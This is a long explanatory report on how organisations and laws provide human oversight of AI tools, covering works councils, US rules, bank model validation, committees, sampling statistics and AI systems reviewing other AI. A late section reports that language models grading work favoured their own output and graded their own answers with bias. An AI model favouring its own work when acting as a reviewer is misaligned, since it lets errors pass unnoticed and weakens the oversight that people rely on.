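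German employment law goes further by giving staff representatives a right to outside expertise at the employer's expense. Employees in many German companies elect a works council to represent them in dealings with the employer. Section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act lets the council call in an outside expert when it needs one. Before 2021, the council had to show that an expert was necessary, which employers could dispute. Since then, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI to do its job.

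The council still has to agree with the employer on who the expert will be, what they will examine and what the work will cost. If they cannot agree, the council can go to a labour court, but this takes time. The two sides can also agree on a permanent AI expert, who could re-examine a tool after each update. By comparison, the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers, but does not provide anyone to help them understand it.

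The right belongs to the works council, not to the individual overseer, and the expert advises on the tool rather than reviewing cases. Many smaller companies have no works council. The Act does not apply to public administration, which has separate rules on staff representation, or to the churches' charitable institutions, which run many German hospitals. A caseworker in a job centre or a nurse in a Catholic hospital therefore could not rely on the Act, although a recruiter at a car manufacturer could benefit from it.

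A law can also specify working time, as the same statute does. A company with 200 to 500 employees must release at least one works council member from their normal job with full pay, and one with 501 to 900 must release two. Parliament could write a similar scale for AI oversight, but the number of employees would be a poor guide to the work involved, because a small company might use a tool that produces thousands of outputs a day. A scale based on the number and risk of the outputs would be better, but harder to write and enforce.

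### American rules

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, applies the strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs' AI scribe is in this category.

For high-impact AI, agencies must test the tool before use, monitor it afterwards, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. They had a year, until April 2026, to put these safeguards in place, and must stop using a tool that does not comply unless a senior AI official grants a waiver. The rules cover both case review and system monitoring, and they already apply, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties. But they do not set a minimum time or budget for either task. An agency's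 impact assessment must include a cost analysis, which would be a sensible place to record the hours that oversight will take.

California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. From January 2027, businesses that let software replace human judgement in important decisions, such as hiring or lending, will have extra duties to the people affected. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses therefore have a reason to give reviewers this knowledge and authority, because having someone merely sign off will not exempt them from the extra duties. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk tool stays high-risk however good the reviewer is. Neither law specifies how long the analysis should take.

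Several states have made rules for health insurance, where the PXDX case caused particular concern. A California law in force since January 2025 allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

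These laws improve on the older requirement for a company doctor to review a claim, because they specify more precisely how the decision must be made. A regulator with access to an insurer's logs could use very short review times, like those reported at Cigna, as evidence of a breach. The laws also focus human review on denials, where a mistake harms the patient most, since insurers may still approve claims automatically.

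These laws require a clinician to decide, but they don't require the insurer to employ enough clinicians. An insurer could respond by hiring more clinicians, refusing fewer claims or pressing the same clinicians to work faster. The first two would serve the purpose of the law. To prevent the third, a regulator would have to check workloads as well as signatures. Some critics, such as the policy researcher Ben Green, doubt that laws requiring human oversight can work as intended at all.

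State insurance laws also leave out many patients because they generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through a large employer. The federal government has also come to oppose some state rules on AI, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such rules in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so insurers have to comply with these laws unless a court or Congress overrides them.

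## How can an organisation provide authority, expertise and money?

Even the most detailed of these laws leave each organisation to decide who can stop a tool, who knows enough to judge it and whose budget pays for the work. Organisations arrange this in four main ways, and large ones often combine them.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a tool | Expertise required | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent validation team | The validators, through the senior manager they report to | Modelling skills and knowledge of the business | The organisation, as a permanent cost |
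| Named officer | The officer, or the executives the officer advises | Risk management and knowledge of the work | The employer, often out of an existing salary |
| Governance committee | The committee, if its rules give it that power | A mixture, spread across the members | The members' departments, in staff time |
| Shared service | Only the organisation that uses the tool | Specialists whom a small organisation could not hire | Members, through fees or staff time, or grant-giving foundations |

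No good trial compares these arrangements, so the evidence for each comes mostly from case histories and from what its rules allow.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have used statistical models for decades to score loan applicants and estimate losses. In 2011, two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, explained in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* how banks should check these models. Their guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get it changed. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

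Suppose a bank's lending department builds a model to score loan applicants. To have the right incentives, the people who validate it should not have built it, use it or gain anything if it passes, and the bank should reward them for rigorous reviews. The validators need modelling skills and a good understanding of lending. They also need explicit authority to challenge the developers and to take their findings to a manager with enough standing to get problems fixed. If they find serious flaws, the bank should keep the model out of use, or tightly limit its use, until someone fixes them, and should reject the model if nobody can.

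Competence and influence are close to what Sterz and colleagues call knowledge and the power to intervene. Unlike Article 26 of the AI Act, this approach also covers incentives.

The regulators also explained why a bank should not leave this work to the model's users. Users tend to question a model when it affects their own results, but they are less likely to do so when an error benefits them. A loan officer who earns a bonus on every loan has little reason to report that the model approves too many people.

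Because influence is easy to claim, the regulators suggested looking for actual cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. A hospital or council could do the same by listing the tools its reviewers have had altered, restricted or withdrawn. If the list is still empty after several years, either the tools needed no changes or the organisation is ignoring its reviewers.

Independent validation can still fail when the business is in a hurry. In January 2012, less than a year after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model to measure the risk of a portfolio that its London traders managed. The bank's task force later reported that reviewers had noticed that the model relied on error-prone manual spreadsheets but had approved it anyway. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The portfolio lost about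 $6 billion that year, though the formula was not the only cause.

In April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter and looser version. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge but defines it by expertise, independence and organisational standing. These are much the same qualities as before, except that the text no longer says anything about how banks should pay validators. Other specific advice has also gone:

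| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| A model with flaws that nobody can fix | Reject it | No explicit advice to reject it |
| Overrides | Record the reasons and check whether overrides improve results | Not mentioned |
| Banks covered | All, with less work for small banks that use few models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
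| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The loss of the advice on overrides is a pity. The old guidance told banks that if overrides consistently performed better than the model, the model probably needed revision. Any employer needs to compare the results of overrides with those of the tool to learn whether its staff overrule it in the right cases.

Under the new text, regulators will also not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. There is a reasonable case for some of this flexibility, because a small bank that examines a trivial model every year may take its only validator away from a risky one. But a validator who wants to delay a profitable model now has less official support.

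The new guidance covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that drafts letters to borrowers. The regulators consider generative AI and agents too new and fast-changing to cover, and leave each bank to work out suitable controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems. Banking therefore gives other employers a good example of how to oversee risk scores, but much less guidance on overseeing drafts and agents.

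### A named officer

A bank can afford a team of validators, but many hospitals and councils start with one person. In England's health service, a national standard called DCB0160 requires organisations that deploy health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician and understand risk management. The officer makes sure the organisation records the software's hazards and prepares a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the software is safe enough to use. A companion standard requires the software's manufacturer to have a clinical safety officer too, so a hospital that receives an update has a named person to ask about it.

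The officer can refuse to approve the safety case, but senior managers remain responsible for the decision to deploy and for the resources. A refusal therefore prevents deployment only if managers do not overrule it. An organisation can give the officer more authority by letting them suspend a tool immediately and requiring managers to give written reasons for switching it back on.

A post like this is most likely to fail for lack of time. Suppose a doctor works as safety officer one day a week, or about 350 hours a year, and the hospital has 20 AI tools. That leaves less than 18 hours per tool, about a quarter of what one of Stanford's audits took. The doctor could read the suppliers' documents and sign the forms but could not measure how the tools perform. If a tool then harmed a patient, the doctor's signature would be on the file, which is the position Elish described in *Moral Crumple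 Zones*.

Other organisations appoint a chief AI officer. American federal agencies must have one under the same White House memorandum that sets the rules for high-impact AI. These officers can waive safeguards for a particular tool, but their role also includes promoting the use of AI. By the standards of the 2011 bank guidance, their incentives are poor, because someone whose success depends on adoption has a reason to grant the waiver. However, a senior official who is enthusiastic about AI may find it easier to get money for testing than a safety officer whom colleagues see as an obstacle.

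The duties of whoever oversees AI tools matter more than their job title. Butcher (2026), in *What Physician Leaders Need to Know About Change Management for AI*, quotes James Merlino, chief operating officer of the Joint Commission, an independent body that accredits American hospitals. Merlino does not think every organisation needs a chief AI officer, but he wants a designated person or group to take on duties that include monitoring the tools and guiding decisions about their use.

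Evidence that named AI officers reduce errors is lacking. The nearest comparison is data protection officers. Some of them lack resources even though they have legal protection, which AI officers usually do not have.

### A governance committee

A committee brings together knowledge that one officer is unlikely to have. A doctor can explain how colleagues use a risk score, a data scientist can interpret its error rate, and a lawyer can say whether the contract allows the hospital to test it. A committee is also well placed to refuse a tool before staff come to depend on it. Butcher describes how the University of California, San Francisco, introduced each of two competing AI scribes in a few clinics so its leaders could compare the quality of the notes and doctors' opinions of them before going further.

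Committees are much less suited to emergencies. In 2024, the previous White House rules required the AI boards of large federal agencies to meet at least twice a year. If a problem comes to light at a random point between two meetings, the average wait is half the interval:

| Who can suspend the tool | Average wait | Extra errors during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A manager on duty | Up to 1 day | 5 |
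| A committee that meets every month | About 11 working days | 55 |
| A committee that meets every quarter | About 32 working days | 160 |
| A committee that meets twice a year | About 65 working days | 325 |

The last column assumes a tool that produces 100 outputs a day and whose daily errors have risen from five to ten. It counts only the errors made after somebody has noticed the rise. A committee can call an extra meeting, but only if someone decides that the problem is serious enough and the members are free.

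Some committees' rules only let them advise, so they cannot stop a department from deploying an AI tool it has bought. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American standards organisation, has published playbooks that cover AI policies and oversight committees, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. These can help a hospital set up a committee, but only the hospital's leaders can give that committee power over other departments.

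A hospital can solve both problems by separating the decision to stop a tool from the decision to restart it. It would agree in advance on results that trigger a suspension, such as a set rise in missed cases, and name a person who can suspend the tool the same day. The tool would then stay off until the committee voted to bring it back, so a delayed vote would no longer allow the errors to continue. Because patients would lose any benefit of the tool in the meantime, the trigger should be higher for a useful sepsis alert than for software that drafts routine letters.

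Committee time is also easy to overlook in a budget. Eight people who each spend an hour a month meeting and another hour preparing use 192 hours a year. That is enough time for almost three audits at Stanford's average, and the committee cannot do its job without audit results to discuss. ONC's survey suggests that hospitals find it easier to name accountable people than to measure their tools.

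### Shared services for small organisations

A small hospital with three models needs about a quarter of an auditor's time, so four such hospitals could share one auditor. Few hospitals have made exactly this arrangement, but several American organisations share some of the work.

The Health AI Partnership, led by Duke University's health innovation institute, publishes free guides on choosing, testing and monitoring AI. It has also given direct help to community hospitals and to health centres that serve people on low incomes. Foundation grants have paid for much of its work. Grant-funded help suits organisations with no money to spare, but it can stop when the grants run out, while the tools still need monitoring. Butcher cites Mayo Clinic Platform, a branch of a large hospital group, as another organisation that offers its AI expertise to others.

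Local governments have a similar network in the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José, California, founded in 2023. Its members, hundreds of public agencies, share model policies, contract terms and a fact sheet for vendors to describe a tool's training data, performance and limits. Members contribute mainly staff time. A town with one small contract may struggle to get answers from a large vendor, but a vendor has more reason to complete a fact sheet that hundreds of customers use. The fact sheet contains only the vendor's own figures, so somebody still has to test the tool on the town's cases.

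The American College of Radiology comes closer to shared system monitoring. Its registry, Assess-AI, collects the output of imaging tools from participating sites and compares it with the radiologists' reports. Each site can compare its results with those of other sites.

Pooling cases across hospitals can reveal a decline much sooner. If the share of brain haemorrhages that a tool misses rose from 5 to 10 per cent, someone would need to examine about 150 haemorrhages to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. A hospital that sees five a month would take two and a half years to reach that number, whereas 30 such hospitals together would take one month. However, if the fault came from a single hospital's scanner, the pooled figures would barely change. The registry would therefore also have to check each site separately, which would again be slow because each site has few cases.

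Another difficulty with comparing AI output to radiologists' reports is that the output can influence the reports. If a radiologist sees that the tool has found nothing and misses the haemorrhage too, the registry records agreement. Stronger automation bias therefore makes the tool appear to perform better. A site could correct for this by having a second radiologist read a small sample of scans without seeing the AI's output.

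These services supply knowledge that a small organisation lacks, but none of them can switch off a member's tool, so a clinic that receives a worrying report still needs someone with the authority to act on it. There is evidence that organisations join and use the services, but not yet that members' tools do less harm as a result.

### What certification adds

An outside inspection could give a hospital's leaders a reason to fund all this. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare. It covers governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring of safety and effectiveness, and staff education and training. Healthcare Dive reports that the fee depends on the organisation's type and size. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not show that any particular AI product is safe.

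Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey group with 18 hospitals, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Certification took three weeks, but the group had already been using its own AI rules for four years. The head of CHAI, which helped develop the underlying guidance, told Healthcare Dive that many of its member health systems were preparing to follow.

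Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) describes how the assessor used the Joint Commission's usual "tracer" method. The assessor picked a tool from the hospital group's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including its vendor contract, evaluation data and risk rating. The assessor then asked staff who used the tool whether they followed it slavishly, found it helpful or even knew it existed. One emergency nurse said the team treated the output as another piece of data, like a white blood cell count.

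This is a much better test than reading a policy, because it checks how the policy is applied on the ward. But tracing a single tool reveals little about the rest. Suppose a hospital has 20 tools and has never properly evaluated five of them. An assessor who picks one tool at random has a 75 per cent chance of missing the problem. If the assessor picks five, that chance falls to about 19 per cent. Interviews also don't measure how many of a tool's errors staff catch, so the certificate would mean more if it required results from planted errors or blind checks.

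Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission's leaders say the certification is meant to suit organisations from major health systems to small rural clinics. Its first holder is a large group with a dedicated team, so its suitability for small clinics is still unproven. Pennic (2026) reports in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* that a smaller programme run by URAC, another accreditation body, gave its first health care AI accreditations to three companies in August 2026.

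### Where to send scarce reviewers

Whichever arrangement an organisation chooses, its reviewers can rarely check everything. They can prevent much more harm by concentrating on outputs where an error is both likely and serious. In this hypothetical example, a hospital's reviewers have ten hours a week, enough for 150 four-minute checks. The harm scores are rough judgements, with an error in an appointment letter counting as 1.

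| Type of output | Number a week | Share with an error | Harm from an error | Expected harm per output | Checks if spread evenly | Checks if ranked by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication instructions | 100 | 2% | 50 | 1.00 | 11 | 100 |
| Discharge letters | 300 | 3% | 10 | 0.30 | 32 | 40 |
| Appointment letters | 1,000 | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 107 | 10 |

Medication instructions have the lowest error rate but the highest expected harm. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors they see, spreading the checks evenly prevents about 21 units of harm a week. Ranking the checks by risk prevents about 90 in the same ten hours.

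The hospital should still check a few appointment letters at random, because its estimates may be wrong. If the tool starts sending cancer patients to the wrong clinic, the harm score of 1 will be far too low, and reviewers who look only at medication won't find out. Random checks are also the only ones that give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. A reviewer who picks the most suspicious letters will find more errors but can't tell how common errors are in the rest.

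The same approach works for whole tools, as in the cheaper version of the 20-tool budget. The organisation should move a tool up the list after an update, a complaint or a change in who uses it.

### What a sample can detect

Utah is trying a scheme that reduces physician review in stages. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

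The company has relief from certain state rules for 12 months. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), this relief is not a state endorsement, and all other laws still apply.

The order of the stages makes sense because nobody knows at first how often the AI will be wrong with real patients, so a physician checks its output before it reaches any of them. Later, the physician's time may do more good elsewhere, particularly because a poor choice of acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong dose of warfarin. How much can be learned from the reviews depends on how many there are.

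Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. A tool that is wrong 3 per cent of the time would still produce 100 correct prescriptions in a row about once in 20 attempts. As a rule of thumb, after n correct outputs in a row, a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/n. That is 3 per cent after 100 patients and 0.6 per cent after 500, if the physician notices every error and later patients resemble the earlier ones.

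In the weekly sample, the chance of including at least one faulty prescription is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the error rate and n is the number of prescriptions in the sample. The table gives this chance for several sample sizes:

| Prescriptions in the sample | 5% are wrong | 1% are wrong | 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
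| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

A weekly sample of 30 prescriptions will quickly expose a tool that is wrong one time in 20, but in most weeks it will contain no errors if the tool is wrong one time in 100. At that lower error rate, reviewers would take about four weeks on average to find the first faulty prescription. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week, patients would by then have received nearly 40 faulty ones.

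These figures also apply only if the reviewer notices every error. If the physician noticed only a third of them, like the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 at a 1 per cent error rate would fall from 63 to 28 per cent. A physician can find more errors by reading a small sample carefully than by skimming a larger one.

Detecting a change in the error rate takes far more cases than finding a single error. If the rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, the physician would need to review about 800 prescriptions to have an 80 per cent chance of recognising the rise. At 30 a week, that would take six months.

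A random sample may include few or no cases from a small group. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2 per cent of patients are pregnant, about one in eight random samples of 100 patients will include no pregnant patients, and most of the others will include only one, two or three. An organisation can address this by checking all the cases in such a group, or a larger share of them, and a random sample of the rest.

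An organisation that copies Utah's stages should also decide when a tool should return to an earlier stage. Five hundred correct prescriptions are evidence about the version of the tool that wrote them. After a significant update, or a serious error in the weekly sample, the physician should go back to approving prescriptions in advance until new results justify relaxing the checks again.

### What is left for frontline staff

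With these arrangements in place, the doctor on the ward no longer has to detect drift or judge whether an update has made a tool worse. The doctor still reviews individual cases and can notice strange outputs that random samples tend to miss.

Staff need a way to report the problems they notice. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident reports, define what counts as an AI-related safety event and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. It also recommends training risk managers in how AI can contribute to harm and setting clear procedures for investigating these reports. The Department of Veterans Affairs' reporting system, which had no AI category, contained no mention of AI.

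Many clinicians may not know that such a channel exists. Healthcare Dive cites a Wolters Kluwer report in which only 27 per cent of clinicians said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance. A button beside each AI output would help, especially if it automatically attached the output, the time and the software version. The doctor would then only need to write a sentence about what looked wrong, not prove that the tool had failed or explain why.

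Someone needs paid time to read the reports and look for connections between them. If two wards report that a tool worked badly for the same kind of patient, that person has a reason to check its results for the whole group. Ten reports a week at half an hour each would take 260 hours a year, or about 15 per cent of a full-time post. Whoever answers the reports should also tell staff what happened next, because people who hear nothing back are likely to stop reporting.

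Staff reports cannot show how often a tool is wrong, because staff do not report the errors they miss. The reports are most useful for helping a reviewer decide where to sample next.

A small clinic may have too few reports of AI errors to see a pattern. In August 2026, the American patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). An outside network can connect similar reports from different hospitals, but it cannot suspend a tool on a particular ward, so the person who answers reports inside the organisation needs to be able to directly contact whoever has that authority.

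## Could vendors or other AI systems do the overseeing instead?

Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan's school of public policy, thinks governments ask frontline staff for oversight they cannot provide. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some tell officials they may depart from its advice, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement.

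Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people cannot do what the policies require, for much the same reasons described in earlier sections. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that the people who review Gmail account bans "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through.

The second flaw is that, if oversight does not work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to use. The agency and the vendor can both answer critics by pointing to the official who has the last word. When the tool harms someone, the blame falls on that official rather than on the people who built or chose it.

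In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending in sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court required that judges receive a written warning about the score's limits, and it barred them from treating the score as the deciding factor. Both safeguards depend on a judge's ability to discount a score without knowing how the company calculated it.

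Green would replace this kind of rule with a two-stage test. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could use the tool only after democratic approval. Under this test, before introducing profiling nationwide, the Polish government would have had to find out whether job centre advisers corrected wrong profiles.

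The evidence for the two flaws is uneven. Many experiments show people missing a tool's errors, but it is too strong to say they cannot catch them, since Allegheny County's call screeners reliably overrode faulty scores. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is plausible but rests mainly on argument and examples. It would take a different kind of study to show how many tools agencies would have rejected without such a rule.

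Green's test would also be expensive if it always required a full trial. Northampton County's randomised evaluation covered 14 months, and a small town could not run a trial like that for every tool it buys. A test with planted errors would cost much less. Either way, the agency would have to repeat at least part of the test after a major update.

### Is it a design problem?

Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. But they think oversight can work if organisations design it properly and give it enough time and resources. They would supplement case review and system monitoring with a third layer, in which a compliance officer enforces the law and the contract.

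They also distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects wrong outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Some of the disagreement about whether oversight works comes from confusing these levels. If doctors and a model together do worse in an experiment than the model alone, that is evidence that they haven't reached the highest level, but a hospital may still need doctors who can take over when the model goes down.

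Gaube and colleagues turned their approach into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other, which an employer would want to know before launch. But filling in a template does not show that overseers catch more errors, and Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight as an unsolved problem. They also concede that real-time human oversight may not be feasible for systems in which several AI agents interact, which may need built-in limits before anyone uses them.

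Green would allow human oversight that has evidence behind it, so the two positions differ mainly on what should happen while the evidence is missing. Green would keep the tool out of use, whereas a designer might introduce it and improve the oversight along the way. Green's default is too strict for software that drafts appointment letters, but it is better for a tool that can lead to people losing their benefits or their children, because they would suffer from the mistakes the organisation makes while it learns.

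### What providers can and cannot check

Green complains partly that vendors escape responsibility, so an obvious remedy is to give them the work of oversight. They could do some of it in far fewer hours. If 1,000 hospitals each audited the same model twice a year, at Stanford's average of 69 hours per audit, they would spend 138,000 hours a year in total. The vendor could run many of the same tests once for each version of the model.

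| Question | Who is better placed to answer it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version make different errors from the old one? | Provider | It has both versions and can run them on the same cases |
| How accurate is the tool for a small group of patients? | Provider | It can pool cases from many customers, if they share them |
| Which data did the developers train it on? | Provider | Customers can only ask |
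| Do the right data reach the tool on time? | Deployer | This depends on local systems, such as an overnight transfer of laboratory results |
| Do staff catch its errors? | Deployer | This depends on their workload, training and authority |
| What happened to the patient or applicant afterwards? | Deployer | The outcome is in its own records, if anyone has it |

A provider can test a tool thoroughly and still be wrong about how well it will work in a particular workplace. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a systematic review of AI in radiology, which found that most algorithms lost some accuracy on data from elsewhere and many lost enough to matter clinically. One reason is that a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. For instance, if one hospital in the training data treats sicker patients, a model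 can score well by recognising a quirk in that hospital's images. More testing on images from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem.

Toma and Yusupov also say that age matters a great deal for fracture-detection software. Children's bones have growth plates, which look different from anything in an adult's wrist, and classifiers trained on patients of mixed ages can produce many false alarms when tested on children. The provider can discover this problem and warn its customers, but only the hospital knows whether its children's clinic has started using the software.

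Providers also have a financial interest in good results, and the earlier evidence on their documentation showed that they often withhold what a customer would need to check their claims. A buyer can use the contract to ask for error rates for each version and each group of patients, notice before an update, the right to run its own tests, and an estimate of how many minutes a proper check takes. Making the provider pay for harm that its own tests should have prevented would give it a stronger reason to disclose weaknesses. Even with these terms, the ward would still need someone present who can switch the tool off.

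### AI that checks AI

An AI reviewer can read every letter a hospital sends and compare each one with the patient's record. It does not get bored, unlike the testers of Claude Code, who became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. It is most useful for deciding which outputs a person should look at.

An AI reviewer with the same abilities as the human one in the earlier example would flag 135 of 1,000 letters, including 40 of the 50 that are wrong. A member of staff who spends four minutes on each letter would need nine hours to check the flagged ones, compared with 67 hours for all 1,000. If that person recognises 80 per cent of the errors they see, they would correct 32, compared with 40 if they read every letter. The hospital would therefore correct four fifths as many errors in about a seventh of the staff time.

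However, ten errors remain among the 865 letters that the AI reviewer passed, and nobody checks those letters. A person would have to check about 220 of them at random, which would take nearly 15 hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one error.

A second AI reviewer could catch some of the rest, but how many depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. In the table below, each AI reviewer misses 20 out of 100 errors. The middle column assumes that the AI reviewers' misses are unrelated. The last column assumes that 15 of the 100 errors are of a kind that no AI reviewer notices. The person catches half of all errors, whatever their kind.

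| Who reviews | Errors missed if misses are unrelated | Errors missed if AI reviewers share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 20 | 20 |
| Two AI reviewers | 4 | 15 |
| Three AI reviewers | 1 | 15 |
| One AI reviewer and one person | 10 | 10 |

When AI reviewers share a blind spot, adding a mediocre human reviewer helps more than adding two more AI reviewers because the person's mistakes are different, though in reality they will overlap with the AI's to some extent. The Spanish family doctors often made the same wrong diagnosis as the AI assistant even when they could not see its suggestions, and a reviewer who knows that software has already approved a letter may read it less carefully. How far human and AI errors converge is an open question, and *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at the centre of its research agenda.

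Limited evidence suggests that AI reviewers do have biases of this kind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An organisation that uses the same model to write and review its documents therefore risks having the model approve its own mistakes.

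The test is small. An earlier round in October used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, where quality is partly a matter of judgement. A model's preference for its own work may matter less when it only has to compare a dose in a letter with the dose in the record. Models are also improving quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent against Epoch's marking scheme in October. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82.

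The other evidence comes from a single brain scan. Toma and Yusupov describe an experiment in which five language models that can read images interpreted the same CT scan, and each then graded all five interpretations. One model reported a bleed when the stroke was caused by a blocked artery, and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. When grading, one model described the damage as recent and another described it as old. The models also differed in how strictly they graded and were biased when grading their own answers. Toma and Yusupov conclude that this undermines the case for language models as automated quality control. One scan cannot support so general a conclusion, and interpreting a scan is much harder than checking a letter against a record. But a hospital would be wrong to take agreement between models as proof that a reading is correct. Disagreement is more informative, because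 it identifies a case that a person should see.

An organisation can reduce the overlap by using a reviewing model from a different company than the model that wrote the output, and by giving the reviewer the underlying records as well as the text. This is not guaranteed to work, because companies train their models on much of the same material. Simpler software is sometimes a better complement. A program that checks whether a newer laboratory result exists, or whether two medicines interact, would have caught two of the three errors in the discharge letter, and it fails in different ways from a language model. Toma and Yusupov suggest adding an algorithm that warns staff when a patient differs greatly from those in the training data.

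Someone still has to check an AI reviewer, but this takes much less work than checking every output. Staff can give the reviewer 100 outputs with known errors and count how many it flags. If it flags 80, its true hit rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. The test is easy to repeat whenever the tool or the reviewer changes, which is an advantage over human reviewers. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so people also need to read a random sample of the outputs the AI reviewer has passed.

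### When the tool is better than the reviewer

All of this assumes that a human check improves the result, but sometimes it makes the result worse. Green gives this as one reason not to require human checks automatically.

A trial from late 2023, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Ethan Goh and colleagues, first drew wide attention to the possibility. It found that GPT-4 gave American doctors no significant benefit. But when the researchers gave the same cases to the model alone, it scored 92 per cent, against 76 per cent for the doctors who could use it, so those doctors were evidently not getting its full benefit.

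The trial is a weak test of oversight, though. The model's score came from three attempts at six cases, and its estimated lead over doctors working without it was 16 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model, while the doctors wrote their own. Many doctors may therefore never have seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92 per cent, in which case they did not overrule it.

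*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. Working together improved the result when people were better than the AI, but tended to worsen it when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more workplaces are likely to be in the second situation now.

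Medical diagnosis may be one of them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents ask questions, order tests and debate the diagnosis, as a panel of doctors would. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time. Generalist doctors were right 36 per cent of the time with reference materials and 22 per cent without them, according to Park (2026) at the Korean news site iNews24. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

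Hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams, and the comparison included neither. It was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Still, a gap of 47 points is too large to dismiss, and the emergency cases were closer to everyday work.

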